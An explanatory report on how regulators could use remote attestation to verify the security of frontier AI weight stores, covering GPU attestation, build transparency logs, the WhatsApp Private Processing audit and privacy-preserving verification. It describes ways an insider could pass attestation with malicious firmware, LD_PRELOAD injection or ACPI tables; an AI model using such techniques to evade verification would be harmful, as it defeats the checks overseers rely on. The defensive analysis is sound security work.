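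### What an NVIDIA GPU attests

Frontier models run mostly on GPUs and similar chips. TDX treats devices as untrusted and blocks them from the VM's private memory, so decrypted weights leave the protected area when they are sent to an ordinary GPU. NVIDIA addresses this with a confidential-computing mode that makes the GPU itself a TEE, with its own signing key and certificate chain.

A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes GPU attestation as its author understood it. The GPU's driver, which runs on the CPU, passes the verifier's request to a processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements. The verifier then checks the certificates, the signature and the measurements much as it would for a TPM quote.

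NVIDIA publishes the GPU's reference values in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. It keeps these files outside its customers' systems, so an intruder in a developer's network can't alter the originals. It is also convenient for a regulator that the values come from a company it isn't checking. The developer, by contrast, probably builds the image that runs in its confidential VM and so supplies the reference values for that image.

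The manifests cover the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The forum question about the driver is reasonable, because the main driver program runs on the CPU, inside the confidential VM. A verifier should look for that program in the CPU's evidence rather than assume that a matching GPU "driver" measurement covers it.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verdict on a GPU contains:

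- the state of the certificates, including whether NVIDIA has revoked them
- whether the nonce matches
- the driver and VBIOS versions, and whether the measurements match the manifests
- whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled
- the GPU's model and unique identifier
- optionally, the GPU's connections to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs to each other

The list has no separate entry for whether confidential mode is on, but Spina and colleagues include the mode among the things a GPU report should contain. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, which describes a commercial service, also says the evidence confirms that the mode is on. This information may come from the measurements or from software inside the VM. A regulator should find out which, because even a genuine GPU with good firmware doesn't protect weights from the host if the mode is off.

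Most users don't check GPU evidence by hand, and can instead send it to the cloud-based NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). According to a joint Intel and NVIDIA post by Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, NRAS fetches the manifests, uses another NVIDIA service to check whether the certificates are still valid, compares the evidence with the manifests, and returns a signed verdict. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service adds that NRAS itself runs in an attested enclave.

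The same page warns that NVIDIA collects the user's IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU. A developer that attested its whole fleet this way would give NVIDIA a fairly good count of the GPUs in its weight store. The developer could instead run NVIDIA's verification software locally, but the software would still need the manifests.

### One nonce for the CPU and the GPUs

A confidential VM that uses a GPU produces two reports, each signed by a different company. Both reports could be genuine but not describe the same system at the same time. For example, an intruder who has loaded old, vulnerable firmware onto a server's GPU could send the verifier today's report from the confidential VM along with an earlier report from a healthy GPU.

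Spina and colleagues deal with this by deriving both nonces from the same inputs. For example, the verifier sends a challenge, c, and the VM has a public key, p. The two values might then be:

CPU report: H(p || c)

GPU report: H("GPU" || p || c)

The verifier knows p and c, so it can compute both values and compare them with those in the reports. The old GPU report fails because it contains a value from an earlier challenge. Including p also ties both reports to the encrypted connection the verifier is using.

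Matching nonces show that the CPU and the GPU answered the same challenge, but not that they are in the same server. A program could forward the challenge to a healthy GPU elsewhere, and Intel's design for joint attestation allows for a GPU that is "local or remote". The verifier therefore relies on the software inside the VM to query the GPUs it actually uses. The CPU's measurements include that software if they extend beyond the VM's firmware.

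AI servers commonly have eight GPUs, and each one reports separately. Under the framework from Spina and colleagues, the server fails if any of its GPUs fails, and the result must include the total number of GPUs and the verdict on each. Without the total, seven passes from a server with eight GPUs would look complete. A careful verifier would also check that the eight identifiers are all different, since one healthy GPU could produce all eight reports.

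Each server produces nine reports in each round of checks, one from the VM and eight from the GPUs, so a thousand servers produce 9,000. Spina and colleagues leave it to whoever plans the deployment to decide whether this is practical at short intervals. They leave to future work the case where many servers train one model together and a verifier needs a single verdict on all of them. Their GPU guidance is informative rather than binding, and the framework is still a draft for public review.

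Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, already offers a hosted service with joint CPU and GPU attestation, which customers can check before sending any data. On AMD servers, a program on the customer's side sends the nonce, checks the CPU evidence itself and uses NRAS to check the GPU evidence. On Intel servers, a service called Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a token that lasts a few minutes. The customer's position is close to a regulator's because it is an outsider checking an AI company's machines, although it wants to protect its own data rather than Cohere's weights.

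### Blackwell, switches and the rest of the rack

The public description of GPU verdicts appears to lag behind the hardware. All three versions of *GPU Claims* define the GPU architecture check as passing for Ampere or Hopper, two older generations. The document doesn't mention Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, or the rack-scale systems that link dozens of GPUs into something like one large computer. Blackwell GPUs may still be able to attest, but a regulator can't use this list to work out what evidence a Blackwell rack produces, and should ask the developer for a sample verdict from each type of machine in its weight store.

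Attestation partly covers switches. A listing of NVIDIA's manifest service on an IETF wiki includes reference values for NVSwitch firmware and for the firmware of a ConnectX-7 network card, so NVIDIA evidently expects someone to measure this firmware. A reference value is useful only if the device also produces evidence and the verifier requests it.

NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode for multi-GPU servers allows unencrypted traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. When a model is too large for one GPU, it is spread over several, which exchange intermediate results and sometimes parts of the weights. This traffic passes through the switches, so a verifier that ignored them in this mode would leave out hardware that handles unencrypted data. NVIDIA provides separate attestation software for Protected PCIe, so a verdict on the individual GPUs may not be all the evidence for such a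 server.

Neither CPU report covers storage controllers or management processors. A management processor is a small computer on the server's main board that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely, often even when it is switched off. Intel's design treats such components as untrusted, so the report leaves them out and the confidential VM's secrecy shouldn't depend on them. A storage controller that handles only encrypted weights can lose or damage them but can't read them. A regulator that received a valid TDX quote would still not know whether the management processor had a default password.

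### Who has to be trusted on each path?

Evidence can reach the regulator directly, or as a verdict from somebody's verification service. Spina and colleagues, half of whom work at the American research organisation MITRE, sort these paths into three types of trust anchor:

- **Type A, silicon-rooted.** The certificate chain runs straight to the chip maker's public root key. The relying party trusts the chip maker's keys and no other service. An AMD report that the verifier checks for itself is an example.
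- **Type B, provider-mediated.** A cloud provider does part of the checking and usually returns a signed token. The relying party trusts the cloud provider as well as the chip maker.
- **Type C, vendor-service-mediated.** The chip maker runs the verification service. The relying party trusts it to run that service honestly and securely, as well as to make sound chips. NRAS and Intel Trust Authority are both of this type.

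One machine can produce more than one type of evidence. Cohere's AMD servers use Type A for the CPU and Type C for the GPU. Spina and colleagues want each piece of evidence to be labeled with its type so that relying parties can apply their own policies, and they stress that the types are not a ranking.

Type B is a problem for a regulator when the company under examination also runs the cloud that checks the evidence. Google, for example, develops frontier models and runs a cloud. If its cloud checked the evidence from its own weight store, Google would be assessing itself. Type A avoids this, but somebody then has to run the verifier and keep its lists up to date. Besides a root key, a Type A check needs current version lists, the identity of the quoting enclave and lists of revoked certificates, according to Intel's instructions for verifying a quote.

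### The four kinds of evidence compared

| | TPM quote | AMD SEV-SNP report | Intel TDX quote | NVIDIA GPU report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Firmware, bootloader and operating system of the machine | Initial memory of one confidential VM | Initial memory of one confidential VM | The GPU's firmware and "driver" measurements |
| Software that starts later | Yes, by extending PCRs | No, unless the VM has a virtual TPM | Yes, by extending RTMRs | Not the programs in the VM |
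| Debug status | Only if the firmware measures it | Policy bit | Attribute bit | Field in the verdict |
| Which device | Identifies the TPM but not the server | Chip identifier, unless masked | Certificate for the processor's PCK | Unique identifier and certificate |
| Who signs | TPM's attestation key | VCEK or VLEK | Quoting enclave's key, which the PCK certifies | GPU's own key |
| Where the chain ends | TPM manufacturer, or cloud provider for many virtual TPMs | AMD | Intel | NVIDIA |
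| Usual trust anchor | A, or B for many virtual TPMs | A | A, or C through Intel Trust Authority | C through NRAS |
| Protects data in use | No | Yes, in the VM's private memory | Yes, in the VM's private memory | Yes, if confidential mode is on |

A weight store may need more than one kind of attestation. A confidential VM's report leaves out the host's firmware and operating system, which the server's TPM can measure. A server that stores encrypted weights and never decrypts them may have no GPU or confidential VM, in which case a TPM quote is probably the best evidence available.

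## How does a verifier get from a hash to a secure configuration?

A matching measurement shows that a server started the expected software, but not that the software would prevent theft. The verifier needs five further steps to judge whether the server is secure, and a gap in any of them can mean that a regulator receives a genuine match from an insecure machine.

| Step | What can go wrong without it |
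|---|---|
| Someone independent reviews the source code | A flaw or a deliberate back door passes every check |
| Someone reproduces the build, or a trusted builder makes it | The reviewed code is sound, but the program on the server came from different code |
| The reviewer or builder publishes a signed reference value | An intruder adds a malicious build to the verifier's list |
| A log records every approved build | The developer approves a special build for one server, and nobody else learns that it exists |
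| The measurement covers the settings | Two servers match, but one of them is open to everybody |

### From source code to reference value

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into a binary, the file of instructions that the processor runs. The server measures the binary, so an auditor who reviews the source code learns about the server only if something links that code to the binary.

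*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small change to firmware could let a malicious system pass attestation. The report comes from consultants at the security firm Trail of Bits, which Meta hired to examine Private Processing. Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp, such as message summaries, inside confidential VMs so that Meta can't read the messages. At the time, someone at Meta compiled the VM's firmware by hand and kept it in internal storage. In the consultants' scenario, an engineer alters the firmware so that it checks only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash when it loads the rest of the system. The change goes out with a legitimate update, so Meta approves and publishes the new measurement. The engineer then searches for a malicious initial file system whose hash starts with the right 4 bytes, which takes about four billion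 attempts and is easy for an ordinary computer. The firmware accepts the malicious file system, and the VM still has the approved measurement.

A **reproducible build** would expose this. Anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets exactly the same binary, so an auditor can rebuild the firmware, hash it and see that the hash differs from Meta's. For this to work, the developer has to fix the exact version of every tool and library and remove anything that varies between builds, such as timestamps. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that full reproducibility is not yet the norm and could be especially difficult for the software that runs AI models, which is complex and often closed.

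The usual alternative is a trusted builder, an automated service that compiles the code and signs a statement, called provenance, of which source went in and which binary came out. The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework grades how far one can rely on provenance. Build level 1 requires that provenance exist, level 2 that a hosted build service sign it, and level 3 that the service also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the people who write the build instructions. The regulator has to trust whoever runs the service, so provenance from the developer's own build system is weaker evidence than a rebuild by the auditor.

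Meta responded to the audit by automating its builds and recording the versions of the open-source components. Its images are still not fully reproducible, and Hess and colleagues consider the problem only partially resolved.

Once the auditor accepts a binary, its hash becomes the reference value and has to reach the verifier unaltered. The IETF has been developing a file format for this, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM). A signed CoRIM file lists the expected measurements and the product and version they belong to. The signature shows who vouched for the values but not how carefully they reviewed them, so a regulator should check whether the auditor or the developer signed the file.

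### Logging every build

A developer could show the auditor a sound build and quietly approve a weaker one for a single server, with a valid signature on both. A transparency log makes this hard to hide. The developer can add entries to this list of approved builds, but nobody can remove one unnoticed.

Apple built such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, it works like this:

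1. Apple enters the measurements of all the code that runs on the servers in an append-only log.
2. It publishes the software itself within 90 days, so that outside researchers can hash it and look for problems.
3. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the servers' attested measurements. It encrypts the request only for servers that match a release in the log.

If an Apple engineer altered one server's software to copy users' requests, iPhones would refuse to use that server unless the engineer logged the altered build. The log entry would be permanent, and researchers would expect Apple to publish the software.

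Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers have to work mostly from binaries. The 90-day delay may be acceptable for a company that mainly fears being caught, but it matters more for a weight store, because a thief who has copied a model's weights keeps them even if a researcher finds the altered build a month later. A regulator would therefore want someone to review each build before it goes into use.

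The verifier must also check the log carefully. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs Meta's log, and WhatsApp refuses to connect to a VM without Cloudflare's signature on its measurement. But Hess and colleagues found that WhatsApp didn't check which log the signature came from. Meta also had test logs that nobody monitored, so an engineer could have entered a malicious build in one and the app would have accepted it. WhatsApp now accepts only certain logs. Entries also never expired, which would have let an engineer bring back an old build with a known flaw. VM builds now expire after three weeks.

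Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash depends on every entry. Anyone who kept yesterday's final hash can get proof that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote that Cloudflare's log is a simple list without such a tree. Outsiders therefore have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it. Meta replied to the auditors that an attacker would need both companies to cooperate.

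Customers' phones check the log whenever they connect to Apple's or Meta's servers. Outsiders don't normally connect to a weight store, so something else has to reject unlogged builds. The service that holds the decryption keys could do this through attested key release, provided that the regulator can verify that service too. The log wouldn't have to be public, since an auditor could keep it.

### Two servers with the same measurement

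A build that has passed review and appears in the log can still run with bad settings. For example, two storage servers, A and B, have the same firmware, bootloader and kernel. With the two-digit toy hash from the explanation of measured boot, the digests 41, 18 and 73 leave each server's register at 11.

After starting, each server reads a file from its data disk that lists who may open the weights. Server A's file lists six engineers, while Server B's lists "all staff" because someone changed it during an outage and forgot to change it back.

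| | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Who can open the weights | Six engineers | All staff |
| Digest of the access file | 25 | 62 |
| Final register, file not measured | 11 | 11 |
| Final register, file measured | 58 | 95 |

If the servers don't measure the file, both send genuine quotes with the value 11 and pass. If they extend the register with the file's digest before reading the file, server A's register ends at 58 (1125 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 58) and server B's at 95. A verifier with 58 as its reference value would reject server B.

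Somebody still has to read server A's file to decide that 58 is acceptable, and the value changes whenever an engineer joins or leaves. The developer might avoid this by naming only a group, "weight-admins", in the file and keeping the list of members in the company's staff directory. The membership list, which is the important setting, would then once again be outside the measurement, and the file's hash would stay the same even if someone added every employee to the group.

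### What WhatsApp's measurement left out

A measurement is complete if it covers everything that could change the behaviour the verifier cares about. Gloria Z considers gaps in coverage perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because an attacker who finds one doesn't need to break any cryptography. The WhatsApp audit found several such gaps in a system that Meta had designed to withstand its own engineers. Six consultants spent four weeks on the audit in February 2025, with access to the source code and the running machines, and reported 28 problems, eight of high severity.

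**Environment variables.** When a VM started, the host gave it a disk image containing configuration files, which the VM neither measured nor validated. One file set environment variables, which are named settings that Linux passes to a program as it starts. The LD_PRELOAD variable makes a program load extra code before its own. An engineer with access to the host could have put malicious code on the disk under an innocent file name and pointed LD_PRELOAD at it. The code would have run with full administrator rights inside the VM and could have read users' messages, and the attestation would still have passed.

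Meta fixed this by restricting the file's variables rather than measuring the file. The VM now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters, all of which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. The verifier can check the software that enforces these rules, so the file can vary safely within them. This follows the general rule in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that a TEE should measure everything it loads or treat it as potentially hostile.

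In a VM, the hypervisor supplies the ACPI tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs, which the VM's kernel runs. The consultants wrote a table for a fake device and confirmed that it could write a value of their choice into the VM's memory. A malicious host could have used this to steal messages or encryption keys. The tables aren't part of the VM's initial memory, so they didn't affect AMD's launch measurement. Meta replaced the VM's firmware with a version that checks the tables against an expected hash, and the launch measurement now includes that hash.

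Meta also logs hashes of its models and prompts. It hashed the contents of each file in a folder, sorted the hashes alphabetically by file name, and hashed the result without including the names. An engineer could therefore submit a folder with a malicious file that appeared to be unused, then rename the files without changing their order so that the VM loaded the malicious one as the model. The folder's hash would stay the same. Meta hasn't changed this, arguing that these files can't run code and that its internal controls make the attack difficult. Hess and colleagues list the problem as resolved in their summary but unresolved in their detailed results, so a regulator that read only the summary would have been misinformed.

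The VM compared these files with the log before its main service started. When the consultants altered a file, the check failed and printed an error, but the main service still started. A reviewer who only confirmed that the check existed would have missed this flaw. Meta has fixed it, and Trail of Bits thinks Meta would have found many of the problems by testing what happens when components misbehave.

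Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 problems and partly resolved four. The other eight were of low or merely informational severity.

A weight store would have similar gaps. Sokolov points out that a verifier can confirm which model a machine is running only if the machine measures the model file, which not every deployment does. Trail of Bits has disclosed flaws that let attackers with access to the disks extract data and change the contents in confidential-computing systems that use LUKS2, the standard Linux disk encryption. A regulator could ask the developer to list everything a machine reads after launch and to state whether the machine measures, validates or simply trusts each item.

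### Certifying what software does

A regulator cares about what software does, but two different builds have different hashes even if they protect the weights equally well. In 2004, two groups of researchers proposed attesting to the software's behaviour instead of its hash.

In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble proposed that a trusted third party examine a configuration and sign a certificate stating that the configuration with hash h has property p. The machine then shows the verifier that it has a certified configuration. For a weight store, p might be "only approved servers can obtain the decryption key". After a patch, the certifier would issue a certificate for the new hash, and the regulator's rule would stay the same. The regulator also wouldn't need to know the exact configuration, which would help a developer that wants to keep it secret.

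*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) has software do more of the checking. Programs run inside a trusted runtime, similar to the one that runs Java programs. The verifier checks the runtime by its hash, and the runtime then examines the program and reports on its behaviour, for example whether it obeys a restriction on the data it sends.

Both proposals still depend on somebody's judgement. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide for every other program whether it behaves in a given way. A runtime can check narrow, precisely defined properties, but somebody has to decide which of them matter and examine the runtime itself. "Stores model weights securely" is too broad for such a check, so property-based attestation hands the job to a certifier, who has to review the code, the build and the settings to judge it. If the certifier makes a mistake, every machine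 with the certified hash passes. The certifier also has to withdraw certificates when someone discovers a flaw.

An independent auditor is the natural certifier for a regulator. Accounting firms already write similar opinions. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains a report by Ernst & Young on Apple's claims about its controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. Property-based attestation would tie such an opinion to particular hashes, so a machine running anything else would fail attestation.

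An experiment shows why the choice of property matters. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) used a TEE to prove that an AI agent's answers had passed through a particular open-source safety filter. They altered the filter's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the agent's answers 100 times, and verification caught every change. But one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. They warn that proving a filter ran does not prove safety. Similarly, a weight store could prove that it runs an access check on every request even if the check lets in the wrong people.

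### Could an auditor review the whole image?

A developer might reply that this is manageable if the software image is small and fixed. An image with no remote login, no way to install software and no external settings would have one hash, and an auditor could read everything the hash covers.

Apple and Meta have both reduced the software in their systems. Apple left remote shells, debugging tools and general-purpose logging out of Private Cloud Compute. Meta cut its base image down to the Linux kernel, the attestation software, a bridge for network traffic and some performance monitoring, and keeps the application in a separate measured container. Removing components also removes many of the inputs that somebody might forget to measure.

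These images are still large. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, although a minimal build uses only some of them. Gloria Z would prefer an image with no kernel, but running a model on GPUs requires a driver, and the driver requires a kernel. Apple could originally rely on its own chips and operating system, but according to *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026), even its new Siri runs on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs.

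They aren't fixed either. Meta releases a new base image every week to pick up kernel updates. The Trail of Bits review took four weeks, left out AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware and drivers, and didn't fully analyse the open-source software that ran the model. Another security firm, NCC Group, reviewed the system separately, and heise online's *Writing Help* reports 49 vulnerabilities across the two reviews. Repeating that work every week would be impractical. An auditor could instead do one full review and then examine only the changes, but this requires reproducible builds. Otherwise, a ten-line change to the source code might come with an unrelated change to the binary.

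Reviewers can also miss flaws. *Beyond Prompt Injection*, published by the security company Sentry in July 2026, described a flaw in Private Cloud Compute for which Apple paid Sentry's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, $150,000. Belfiore (2026) explains in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* that an error in a start-up check let Selmanaj write files with the highest privileges on a server and then redirect data about AI requests to his own machine. The flaw was there even though Apple had stripped this software down and invited researchers to examine it. Since the flaw was in Apple's own code, a vulnerable server would presumably have matched the log.

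A full review is most realistic for the key service. It has to check evidence and release keys, and it needs no GPU, so its image could be much smaller than Meta's and change less often. But the servers that receive the keys run the model, and they need the GPU drivers and model-serving software that are hardest to review.

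## Can a regulator check the evidence without seeing the developer's security details?

A regulator can check the evidence without seeing the developer's security configuration, but only if a person or program it trusts can see it. If the software behind a measurement is secret, a verifier learns only that "something with this digest is running", as Imamura writes in *Attestable Audit* (2026). The verifier then has to trust whoever supplied the reference value. For a weight store, that would usually be the developer.

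The developer could instead give the regulator the logs and inventories that explain its measurements. But those records would show a thief how to attack the weight store, and a thief who couldn't get into the developer's network might try to steal them from the regulator's.

### What raw evidence gives away

Spina and colleagues list the evidence that a thorough verifier would collect. Most of it would help a thief.

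| Evidence | What a thief could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Boot measurements and firmware versions | Which published flaws may still work |
| IMA log | The path and hash of every measured file, including the security tools |
| Software bill of materials, an inventory of components and their versions | Which outdated libraries to target |
| List of loaded kernel modules | Which monitoring software is running, and which isn't |
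| Records of programs started and network connections | What normal activity looks like |
| Allowlist of network destinations | Where a server can send data without raising an alarm |

The last two may be the most sensitive. Spina and colleagues concede that an attacker who stays within a server's expected behaviour won't trigger an alarm, so a thief with the list of expected behaviour would know how to stay within it.

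They also specify who should see each item. The company that runs the application sees nearly everything, its cloud provider sees only the hardware report and firmware versions, and an end user sees the hardware report and a summary. The four viewpoints they consider do not include a regulator's.

Sending only the hashes may not keep the files secret, because anyone who can guess a file's contents can hash the guess and compare. A thief who obtains the hashes can identify a server's Linux kernel by hashing every public release. Secret settings may be guessable too. A file with 20 yes-or-no settings has about a million possible versions, and a laptop could hash them all in seconds. Imamura's argument that hashes reveal nothing therefore assumes that the hidden files are too unpredictable to guess. The developer can make them so by adding a long random string to each file before hashing it.

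### An auditor who passes on only a verdict

The simplest solution is property-based attestation with a cleared auditor as the certifier. The auditor reads the configuration on the developer's premises, as Illinois law already allows, and the regulator learns only whether the servers match what the auditor approved.

The regulator has to trust the auditor's competence and honesty. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) discusses this as the "recursive oversight" problem, in which the auditor also needs to be checked. An auditor with several frontier developers as clients would also be an attractive target, because its notes would describe every client's defences.

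### Checking inside the machine

Spina and colleagues propose a "split verifier" design that moves the verifier to the evidence. One program on the server gathers the evidence, and another, the appraiser, compares it with the reference values. The appraiser runs inside the TEE or right beside it and sends out only a signed result, which gives a verdict on the hardware and firmware, the software image and the running system. Checking the evidence locally also saves bandwidth, since a check of the kernel's memory may cover gigabytes of data.

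The regulator now relies on an appraiser that runs on the developer's own machine. The TEE's evidence can identify the appraiser's code, but the appraiser's settings matter just as much. Spina and colleagues warn that a misconfigured or tampered appraiser could issue false passes with valid signatures. They recommend adding to the evidence a hash of the appraiser's policy, which includes the reference values, enabled checks and thresholds.

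They also divide the reference values into two tiers. The platform vendor sets the upper tier, which covers the kernel and the monitoring software, and the vendor's customer can't override it. A frontier developer with its own data centres might be both vendor and customer, so the division would achieve nothing. It would help a regulator if an independent auditor held the signing key for the upper tier.

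The program that sends out the results could also hide a failure. The framework therefore records every result in a public, append-only log, where a discrepancy would reveal the hidden failure. A weight store should not publish a list of its failing servers, so the auditor or the regulator would have to keep the log privately.

A regulator may care more about whether the developer has kept particular promises than about the overall verdict. The appraiser can sign a separate statement for each security control, such as a requirement to disable debugging. Each statement identifies the control and the evidence that satisfies it, and includes the time and a counter. If the machine later fails any check, all of its outstanding statements become invalid. This would suit the state laws, under which compliance mostly depends on whether a developer has followed its own published framework. The appraiser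 could sign a statement for each promise in the framework that a machine can check.

The controls would come from existing catalogues, such as the U.S. government's NIST SP 800-53. Spina and colleagues describe their approach as a methodology, not a certification. It covers only technical controls, and they have not yet published the full mapping from evidence to controls. That mapping matters because somebody has to decide which settings satisfy a broadly worded control. The statements would also have to name the type of evidence without reproducing it, since reproducing it would reveal the developer's security details.

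### A checking program that both sides have read

The developer and the regulator could instead agree on a small program that checks a secret file, and run it in a TEE. *Confidential Computing Proofs*, by Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, illustrates this with a boat rental. The owner wants to know that a customer is at least 30, licensed and insured, but the customer doesn't want to hand over documents that prove this. The customer reads the owner's checking program, runs it on the documents in a TEE and sends back only the signed result.

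The same method works for server A from the earlier example, whose access file lists six engineers. Suppose the regulator lets the file name at most ten people and no groups. The developer doesn't want to reveal the names, since a thief could bribe or deceive the engineers.

1. Both sides read the checking program and agree to it.
2. The developer runs the program in a TEE and gives it the access file.
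3. The program hashes the file, which gives 25, and applies the rule. The TEE signs a report containing the program's own measurement, the digest 25 and the verdict "pass".
4. Server A's register stands at 11 after the kernel loads. The server extends it with the file's digest and signs a quote with the final value, 58.

The regulator calculates that extending 11 with 25 gives 58, so server A has loaded the file that passed. It does this without seeing any names. Server B's file, which lists "all staff", would fail the check. If the developer presented server A's report for server B, the regulator would notice that server B's quote contains 95, not 58.

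Imamura extends this to software that the developer compiles from secret source code. One TEE compiles the code, using a technique that Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025, and another audits it. Leaving out a few entries, the two signed reports contain:

Build report: (h_S, h_C, m_B)

Audit report: (h_S, h_C, rules, verdict)

Here h_S is the hash of the source code, h_C is the hash of the build settings, and m_B is the measurement that the finished program should produce. The verifier checks that h_S and h_C are the same in both reports and that the server's own measurement equals m_B. If so, the server is running software compiled from the audited code. The developer discloses neither the code nor the program, and doesn't need a reproducible build. The server doesn't have to be a TEE, because a TPM quote with an IMA log can supply the measurement.

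Imamura's prototype is the closest to server security, but it is small. It checks the syntax of one Python script, scans the script for common security mistakes with an open-source tool called Bandit, and signs the result. It shows how to produce the audit report but leaves out the rest of the chain.

Imamura also notes that a developer can cheat by running many audits and showing the regulator only the favourable ones, so the regulator has to set the rules in advance instead of accepting whatever reports arrive. The checking machine should also belong to a neutral third party, because someone with physical access to a TEE may be able to forge its reports.

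### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the TEE that does the checking. The developer proves that it has a file that matches a given hash and satisfies the agreed rule, without revealing anything else about the file. The regulator doesn't have to trust a chip maker for this step.

Producing the proof takes more computation than checking it. Russinovich and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and so have a commercial interest in confidential computing, put the overhead of a recent TEE at under 10%. Producing a zero-knowledge proof takes several orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself. For example, proving possession of a valid chain of web certificates required a system of 3 million equations, which would take one to two minutes to prove with recent methods. Checking is fast in both cases. A laptop verifies a compressed AMD attestation report of about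 640 bytes in 13 milliseconds. The smallest zero-knowledge proofs are 64 bytes and take less than a millisecond to verify, while one method for large computations produces proofs of about 9 kilobytes that take about 100 milliseconds.

Imamura concludes that zero-knowledge proofs are impractical for compiling software or having an AI model review code. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, finds them too resource-intensive for running large language models, and finds the same of two related techniques: computing on encrypted data and splitting a computation among several parties.

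Counting the names in an access file takes much less computation. A proof that took a few minutes would be acceptable for a file that changes once a month, so such proofs are probably practical for a weight store, although they are usually considered impractical. But the proof would show only that a file with a certain hash satisfies the rule. The regulator would still need a hardware-signed quote to know that the server had loaded that file.

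The approaches differ mainly in who sees the configuration and whom the regulator has to trust. All of them depend on the chip maker at some point, and Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that hardware is hard to audit.

| Approach | Who sees the configuration, besides the developer | What the regulator sees | Whom it must trust, besides the chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence | The regulator | Everything in the logs | Its own experts |
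| Cleared auditor | The auditor | A verdict | The auditor |
| Split verifier | Nobody | A verdict on each layer | Whoever wrote the appraiser and its policy |
| Single-control statements | Nobody | A list of the controls that the machine meets | The same people, and whoever mapped evidence to controls |
| Agreed checking program | Nobody | The program, a hash and a verdict | Nobody, if it can review the program |
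| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | The rule, a hash and a proof | The proof software and its cryptography |

### Prototypes that test models

Most working prototypes test AI models, not servers. In these tests, the developer wants to hide the model's weights, and the auditor wants to hide the test questions so that the developer can't train the model on them. A TEE can protect both secrets more easily than a zero-knowledge proof can, because whoever produces the proof has to know all the secret inputs.

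*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. The enclave creates a key pair and attests to the public key. The developer and the auditor each check that attestation, then the developer encrypts the model to the key and the auditor encrypts the test to it. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox and releases one aggregate score, with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave confirms that it has loaded the model with that hash.

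The tests used a small version of Llama 3.1 and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Costs are per 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

| Set-up | Cost | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| No enclave, one NVIDIA L40S GPU | $0.12 | 202 |

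The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same four cores without one. Most of the extra cost came from renting a machine twice as large, because an enclave shares its machine with an ordinary host system. The enclave was only about 10% slower, which added little to the cost. Schnabl and colleagues also give a figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but that is for the four cores without an enclave. The enclave itself cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

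These figures mainly support using GPUs with confidential computing. Schnabl and colleagues expected such GPUs to bring the overhead down to about five times, and newer results are much lower. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The auditors could inspect the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Confidential mode added 33–38% to the running time, mostly because the inspection tool forced the CPU to send the GPUs many small instructions over an encrypted link. In normal use, confidential mode added 6.7% for this model. The post was published by Tinfoil, which makes the product Pour Demain used.

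Each of these systems needs its own protocol. *Cove* (2026) is a framework for building audits from reusable steps, so that parties who distrust one another don't have to establish a new chain of trust each time. For a weight store, those parties might be the developer, an auditor with secret tests and a cloud provider with its own firmware. Cove's open-source version runs on Intel TDX through Phala's software, and its creators have demonstrated it on a confidential benchmark.

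A more flexible idea is the "auditor in a box", an AI model with public weights that runs in a TEE and reads a company's internal records. Both sides sign a plan that specifies the records, the prompts, any additional code and the permitted output. A regulator could ask whether anyone obtained administrator access to the key service last month without an approved request, and receive only a yes or no. This would be hard to check with an ordinary program because the answer may be spread over thousands of tickets and messages.

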